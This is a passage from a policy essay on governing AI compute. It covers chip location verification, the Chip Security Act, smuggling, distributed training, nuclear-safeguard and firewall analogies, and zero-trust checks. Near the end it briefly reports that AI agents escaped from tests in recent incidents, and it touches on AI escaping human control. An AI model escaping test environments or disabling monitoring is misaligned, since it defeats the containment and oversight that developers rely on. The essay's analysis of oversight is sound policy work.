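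Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considered the method harder to fool than GPS. It is much less precise, but export enforcement usually only needs to know which country a chip is in. A slow reply proves little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. Regulators would therefore have to treat a missing or late reply as a lead to investigate.

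Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared this method with several others. They required a method to be accurate, repeatable, verifiable and secure. Roughly, "verifiable" means that an overseer can confirm the method's answer, and "secure" means that a cheat can't fake it.

Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections of mailed-in chips, inventory software, GPS, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to all fell short on security. Some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

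The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than signal timing. The ranking therefore holds across the assumptions the team varied, although a simulation can't establish how smugglers would actually respond.

The team also found that signal timing has serious limitations. They would keep physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Location checks should produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said how much smuggling they would deter is "unknowable".

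A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even a correct location is now much less useful for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The November rule on data centres addresses this problem directly, so it complements location tracking.

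The same article argues, less convincingly, that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. IAPS found that a software-only version of signal timing was feasible and fairly cheap. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports tracking, that the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing, and its trade association had publicly called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible".

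### The Chip Security Act

Those requirements are in the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In March 2026, a House committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips.

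The Commerce Department could choose a weak mechanism, and companies could then comply with the law without giving regulators reliable information. Besides signal timing, the options in the draft include inspections and statements from the companies themselves. Faisal more recently described the bill as calling for location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET judged inventory software insecure.

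Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House version calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is sound. Inspections need to be random or at very short notice.

Both sides of the debate have money at stake. Sputnik, citing NBC, reports that three companies backing the bill develop location technology, while the chip makers' association fears losing exports.

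In July, lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill, a plan Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this his first sign of support. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December the measures were not yet law.

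If Congress passes the House version this month, Commerce could take until December 2027 to require the mechanisms. Nvidia has already announced a similar requirement. On 30 November, it said smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

### Chinese chip production and the tools it needs

Despite these leaks, the controls still seem to keep Chinese developers short of compute. If they could buy enough good chips at home, few would pay smugglers for American ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese AI companies make up for their compute shortage in the short term. Nvidia also sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China last quarter, according to Faisal. These facts are good evidence that there is a compute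 gap between the two countries, but not of how large it is.

China could eventually produce enough of its own chips to make the American controls irrelevant. US licences and location checks cover American technology, so they wouldn't apply to a chip that China designed and made without it. Supporters of the H200 sales hoped that access to American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them. Tang and Tran found no sign that this was working, since China was still pushing to build its own chips and the software for them.

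But China also has to make the chips, and chipmaking machines come from even fewer suppliers than chips do. The MATCH Act, another of the measures attached to the defence bill, would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. US controls already cover ASML's most advanced machines, but the company has told investors to expect about 20% of this year's revenue from China, so Chinese factories still depend on it for some tools. Restricting servicing is particularly useful because it affects machines China has already bought.

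This control could weaken too. Negotiators have already softened the servicing rules from a ban to a requirement for US permission, and the bill gives America's partners 150 days to align their controls with it. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have a lot of influence over how well the control works.

How long the advantage lasts depends on how many chips China can make and how good they are. The evidence here shows that China is determined to replace American chips, but not how soon it could. American control over the supply therefore looks useful for the next few years but unlikely to be permanent.

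Ansari cites an estimate that a component built into chips to measure how much training they do would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that the present concentration of chip manufacturing may not last much longer than that. Governments that want to use this chokepoint should therefore start with methods that work on today's hardware, such as licences, inspections and signal timing.

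### What an outsider can learn from a large data centre

The size of the biggest data centres gives overseers a more lasting advantage. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is enough for around 80,000 households. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers data centres this large impossible to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. Infrared images can also reveal their heat.

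Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Software that also uses data from inside the data centre has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against an operator who tries to disguise the work.

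Spotting data centres from satellite images is also of limited help against smuggling. An analyst who finds a new data centre in China still doesn't know whether its chips are smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made. The images would be more useful for checking an international agreement to limit large data centres, because the origin of the chips wouldn't matter.

### Training spread over several sites

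Developers usually put their training chips close together because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. They can divide the work by training several copies of a model at once, each on its own share of the data, and regularly combining what the copies have learned. Newer methods combine the copies much less often. Kryś and colleagues report that these methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500, so the copies could be far apart and connected by ordinary internet links.

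They distinguish two uses of this technique. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. This helps companies that can't get enough electricity in one place, but it doesn't necessarily make the data centres harder to find. Rahman cites a feasibility study with an example of 23 linked data centres drawing 10 gigawatts in total, which is still an average of more than 400 megawatts each.

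In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet with no central coordinator. This is harder to oversee because there may be no single company to inspect or order to stop. But no project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the public results were modest. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, and these models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size.

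Public training runs over the internet have grown since then. Rahman discusses Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, judging by its name. Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models, has nearly 40 times as many. Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, but by that measure, training over the internet still appears to be far from the frontier.

A well-resourced developer might do better than these public projects. Rahman's simulation suggests that such a developer could train a large model across many small sites to avoid oversight, though less efficiently than in one large data centre.

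Spreading training across smaller sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant and the companies with the most chips to stay ahead. It mainly weakens oversight that relies on spotting large buildings. Rahman's proposed countermeasures include tracking chips, using forensic accounting to guard against hidden purchases, and encouraging whistleblowers. If training moves to smaller sites, regulators will need better records of who buys chips and where they go. The smuggling estimates show how incomplete those records are now.

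## The arguments: how far the network-security comparison carries over to AI

People who disagree about AI chokepoints mostly accept the same evidence on smuggling, open-weight models and cheaper training, but they differ over which danger a control should prevent and how long it has to work. The company firewall is one precedent for such controls, though a poor one in some respects. Nuclear inspections are another precedent, and they have lasted much better than the firewall.

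### Why some people expect chips to stay governable

Gretzinger, in *The Chip, Not the Code*, a personal newsletter, makes one of the strongest optimistic cases. Gretzinger argues that governments failed to control encryption because it is mathematics, which anyone can copy for free. The methods for building a frontier AI model are public too, but using them takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and metal "can be counted, located, and denied". Gretzinger accepts that nobody can restrict weights once they are out, because they are just a file, so the argument is about who can produce the next frontier model.

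Gretzinger adds that nobody can smuggle a training run, but people have smuggled the chips needed for one. Gretzinger also thinks that training distributed over the public internet effectively doesn't work, but several groups have trained models that way, although those models were well behind the frontier. The physical nature of chips therefore makes evasion harder but not impossible.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to find the point at which enforcement would fail under a hypothetical international agreement that forbids training above some amount of compute. Enforcers would have to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to those data centres, and find any hidden chips.

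As methods improve, smaller and smaller clusters become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcers could still police the data centres they know about, because whoever controls a building can cut its power. Tracking new chips should also remain feasible while so few factories make them. But enforcers would fail to find hidden chips. This table gives sizes in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

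| H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

In one test, software searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a 10 MW data centre can already hold a lot of compute. At its rated speed, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 12 days and a 10^26 run in about four months. Even 1,000 could reach the EU's threshold in four months, and the building that housed them might pass for part of a hospital.

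Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once. Each year they delay adds to the number they would have to find.

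### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided they had to. Barnett's employer, MIRI, wants a halt to advanced AI development, but the question also matters to people who don't, because a government that only wants to slow AI down or require certain safety methods also needs to be able to monitor chips.

Barnett identifies 15 ways to lose the option, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

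| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance fails | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds erode | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
| Catastrophically dangerous models appear | Developing them; releasing them; releasing models that can run autonomously | | |
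| Restraint becomes politically infeasible | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence |

Everything in the "almost impossible" column involves information. Researchers can't unlearn a more efficient method. A trained model is a file of perhaps a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies of it on different machines. Even a government that deleted every copy couldn't prove to its rivals that it had. Because running a model takes so few chips, Barnett wants governments to prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained at all.

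The failures also make each other worse. If better methods make small clusters dangerous, inspectors have to visit more buildings, including military ones, which gives states more reason to refuse inspections. Refusals leave more chips untracked, and somebody could use the better methods on those chips.

These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and the paper gives no probabilities or dates. Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, however expensive. But most of the measures Barnett recommends now are modest: recording where chips are, limiting chipmaking equipment to a few countries, funding research on monitoring, and encouraging small customers to rent chips instead of buying them. These would be worth considering even if governments had much more time to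 act.

The plan for actual restraint is less secure. It relies on a training threshold, and Barnett accepts that governments would have to limit research to keep it effective for more than a few months. Those limits would be hard to verify and would matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Several layers, more time, or fewer controls

Chatham House concludes from the record of export controls that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It wants the United States and its partners to combine compute thresholds with limits on what people can ask hosted models to do and checks on who can access advanced models through the cloud, so that an adversary would have to get around all of them at once. It warns that this needs shared rules, because evasion tends to happen in the gaps between countries.

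The benefit of layering depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of three independent layers stopped 80% of attempts, 0.8% would get through all three. But somebody who downloads an open-weight model avoids the limits on queries and the cloud checks, and if the model was trained below the threshold, its developer avoided the remaining layer too. Against that user, three layers are little better than one. They should do more against a company that wants to train a large new model, because training one takes chips, a data centre and usually a cloud provider.

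Others think controls can achieve delay at most. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any given time and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, which keeps the number of developers small, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper until almost anyone can have it.

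Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner therefore wants governments to use the period before a capability spreads, called the "adaptation buffer", to prepare vaccines, upgrade security and plan how to recover from attacks. Toner supports controls that lengthen the buffer, but admits that it might still be too short.

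Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton go further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think serious attempts to stop the spread of AI would do more harm than good. Because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, a government determined to contain a capability would have to restrict the open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. It would have to do something similar for the next powerful technology.

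Kapoor and Narayanan point to two earlier cases, encryption and internet worms. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The lasting defence against worms was better software and faster repairs, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

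Their case is stronger against permanent controls than against temporary ones, which they partly accept. They call chip export controls a modest intervention and say that early government access to new models could give defenders time. They also concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. If governments neglect those defences, removing controls brings the attacks sooner without making society resilient.

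Some of this disagreement arises because Toner and Barnett are addressing different dangers. Toner says that the argument about buffers covers misuse by criminals and terrorists, not AI systems that escape human control. Barnett is worried mainly about models that could cause a catastrophe or help to build others that could, and even much faster patching wouldn't address that danger. But Toner's argument is still a problem for Barnett's plan, because the ability to cause a catastrophe is also a fixed level of capability that gets cheaper to reach over time.

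### Where the firewall comparison holds and where it breaks

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. People can use it to anticipate what may go wrong, and the differences can help explain why a policy that worked for one technology won't work for the other. A comparison between AI and firewalls can be useful in the same ways.

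The most obvious similarity is that useful channels attract users. Staff left the company network for cloud services and phones that helped them do their jobs, and people now choose open-weight models for price, privacy and reliability. This makes such channels much harder to close than ones that only criminals would want.

Exceptions also accumulate in both cases. AstraZeneca had 2,500 undocumented firewall rules, and the US chip rules now include case-by-case licences, an exemption for recommendation systems and lighter requirements for American companies. Each of these exceptions has a sensible reason. The chip rules are in better condition than the firewall was, because the government publishes them and lawyers study them closely. But somebody still has to consider how the exceptions work together, and apparently nobody did when the government dropped the Diffusion Rule in 2025.

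Each controller also sees only what passes through its own chokepoint. An employer's logs omit what employees do on their own phones, a provider's logs omit the use of downloaded models, and customs records omit smuggled servers.

Chips differ from firewalls in ways that make them a better chokepoint. An employee could open a second route around a firewall with almost no money or effort, and a thousand colleagues could copy the method. Evading chip controls means buying, hiding and powering each chip. Smugglers can do this on a large scale, but the second thousand chips cost them about as much as the first.

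States can also punish. A company could dismiss an employee who used a forbidden tool, but if a quarter of its staff did so, it had little wish to dismiss them all. A government can prosecute smugglers, fine developers and cut a foreign firm off from its suppliers. Hatz describes a more extreme proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Punishment works on companies and states with property to lose, but much less well on an anonymous person with a downloaded model.

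A company can recover from a breach by resetting passwords, wiping its machines and restoring its files, but a government can't recover a released model. A single failure may therefore end control over that model for good. In this respect the firewall's history is too reassuring, because companies had the chance to learn from their mistakes.

It is also too slow. Companies had about two decades to replace the perimeter, whereas open-weight models follow hosted ones within months.

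The firewall is a good guide to API monitoring, where users can easily leave and nobody can take back what has leaked. Chip controls are much more like controls on a scarce material, so the firewall is a poor guide to them.

### Nuclear safeguards, a control that has lasted

The comparison also suffers from selection bias. The corporate perimeter is well documented largely because it failed, and someone who studies only failed controls will conclude that controls generally fail. Nuclear safeguards are a useful check on this bias because they have lasted for more than half a century.

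The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. States declare their material, and the agency keeps accounts of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how inspectors check those accounts with visits, cameras, seals and other devices that reveal tampering. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

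According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the first IAEA safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The IAEA reports that by 2024 it was applying safeguards in 190 states, and that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites that year.

Safeguards have also failed badly. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. Inspectors had missed it even though some of the work took place in buildings next to those they were inspecting, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. Iraq had bypassed the safeguards almost literally, because inspectors were checking whether states diverted material they had declared, and Iraq had not declared the programme.

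Member states then repaired the system. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year reappraisal, which ended in 1997 with a new type of agreement meant to help the agency find undeclared material and activities. States agreed on this remedy six years after the discovery, much faster than companies managed with the perimeter, although adoption took longer. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) implies that about 138 states now have the additional agreement in force. As in network security, exceptions last a long time. The EU complains in the same statement that some states still use an outdated exemption for small quantities of material, more than 20 years after the agency's board decided to revise it.

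Nuclear safeguards have proved more durable than the firewall, and the usual explanation is physical scarcity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of enriched uranium, whereas AI capabilities have no such physical signature. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise credit the difficulty of getting enriched uranium. Unlike the compute needed for a given AI capability, the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb hasn't fallen sharply, so the agency's measure is still meaningful.

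But scarcity explains less than it seems to. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) studies the history of the gas centrifuge, most often used to enrich uranium, in twenty countries. It concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled parts, and that other countries would have great difficulty detecting a secret programme. Kemp told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

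On Kemp's account, the technology chokepoint decayed much as the network perimeter did, but most states still didn't build weapons. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but didn't go on to build weapons. Kemp credits trade, security ties and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons for this restraint. The effects of scarcity and politics are hard to separate with only one history to study, but if Kemp is even partly right, safeguards lasted in part because most states didn't want to evade them.

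The US chip controls resemble the part of the nuclear system that decayed, because they deny technology to a rival that wants it badly and is trying to make its own. The part that lasted was a bargain that benefited its members. Hatz's review includes the argument that the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later treaty became possible once both superpowers saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. No such bargain currently exists for AI chips, and even a good one would bind states but not the individuals who might misuse a downloaded model.

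Verification also seems to matter. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states have notoriously violated the convention. This is only one contrasting case, and biological material is also harder to count than uranium, though that makes it a closer match for AI models.

Safeguards are now under severe strain in Iran. Inspectors have had no access to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, Murphy reported in November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). In June the IAEA (2026) said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material there. It couldn't draw a conclusion for 2025 about the material it couldn't verify, which includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards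 Agreement with Iran* (2026).

Oversight was lost because Iran refused access after an attack, not because of a technical advance. The most forceful kind of enforcement was thus followed by less oversight, which is a caution for advocates of deterrence for AI. However, the agency reported publicly what it could no longer verify, which AI providers usually have no duty to do.

### Why decay can go unnoticed

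Safety researchers have long studied how protections wear away without anybody deciding to remove them. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described the process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Work has to be profitable, manageable for staff, and safe. Managers notice at once when costs rise, and staff notice when they have too much to do, but nobody notices a slightly smaller safety margin. Small, sensible adjustments therefore move the work closer to the safety limit, and people learn where that limit was only when an accident happens.

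AI providers face the same pressures. Making a classifier less sensitive stops customers' complaints immediately, while any extra misuse goes undetected. A company could loosen the classifier every few months, with a good reason each time, and end up with a much weaker control than anyone would have approved in one step.

Rasmussen also saw a danger in having several layers of protection. When one layer weakens, the others usually prevent an accident, so the people responsible for that layer get no warning. Each team can also justify a shortcut by pointing to the other layers. This complicates Chatham House's advice. Layers are still better than a single gate, but somebody has to test each one separately, or they may all weaken together.

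Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argues that every controller relies on a model of the system it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the model no longer matches the system, often because one part of the system changes and the rest doesn't. Training thresholds fit this description well, because the EU's law still contains a 2023 model of how AI is developed.

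The remedy that follows from Leveson's work is to write down the assumptions behind a control and check them regularly. For a training threshold, a regulator could test a few of the best models below the line each quarter. If those models can do what the threshold was supposed to catch, the regulator would learn within months that the assumption had failed. For API monitoring, the check could be undercover testing, which would show how much misuse a provider misses. These checks require little money and no new theory, but someone must have a duty to carry them out.

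These theories have the same weakness as the firewall comparison. Rasmussen and Leveson worked largely from accidents, so they explained more about controls that drifted than about controls that held. The workers they studied also mostly wanted the plant to be safe, while some AI users are trying to defeat the controls. Drift theory therefore helps explain how relaxation and loss of meaning can go unnoticed, but it is less useful for understanding deliberate bypass.

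### What an AI version of zero trust would check

Zero trust moved the check close to what a company wanted to protect, so the route a request took no longer mattered. The closest AI counterpart would protect the things a malicious user wants to reach and focus less on the model. Several critics of export controls reach a similar view without mentioning zero trust. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation. Banks prevent fraud by examining payments rather than trying to control who owns a computer.

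| Check | Who runs it | Does it work if the attacker uses an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers | Yes |
| Checking identity and device at every login | Owner of the system | Yes |
| Fixing software flaws quickly | Software makers and users | Yes |
| Limiting what an AI agent may do in an account | Owner of the account | Yes, if the agent has to use the account |
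| Controlling what a chip may run | Chip maker or regulator | Only on chips with the mechanism |
| Checking customers and their prompts | AI provider | No |

DNA screening, for example, could catch someone who uses a downloaded model to plan a biological attack. No AI provider sees the person's questions, but they may still have to order DNA, and the supplier can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. This check works equally well against someone who used a textbook. Kapoor and Narayanan make the broader point that such an attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which offer places to intervene.

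Automated defenders could help watch these places. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and react when something departs from it. These systems would have the same trouble with false alarms as a provider's classifiers, and somebody would have to keep them from drifting. But they would run on the defender's own machines, so an attacker couldn't avoid them by switching to another model.

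Zero trust could also apply inside AI companies. In the summer's incidents, agents escaped from tests partly because developers trusted the test environment, just as companies once trusted whatever was behind the firewall. A stricter design would give each agent only the access its task requires, check every connection it tries to make, and keep the monitoring where no agent can switch it off. People who run open-weight models can take the same precautions, but those who want their agents to do harm won't.

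Some harms don't pass through any point where access could be checked. A scammer with a persuasive model needs only a victim who answers the phone, and political propaganda doesn't pass through any system that could reasonably require a licence. Even where checks are possible, zero trust protects only the systems where someone has set it up. Large companies took years to adopt it, while a small hospital has older equipment, fewer staff and, on current estimates, a few months to prepare.
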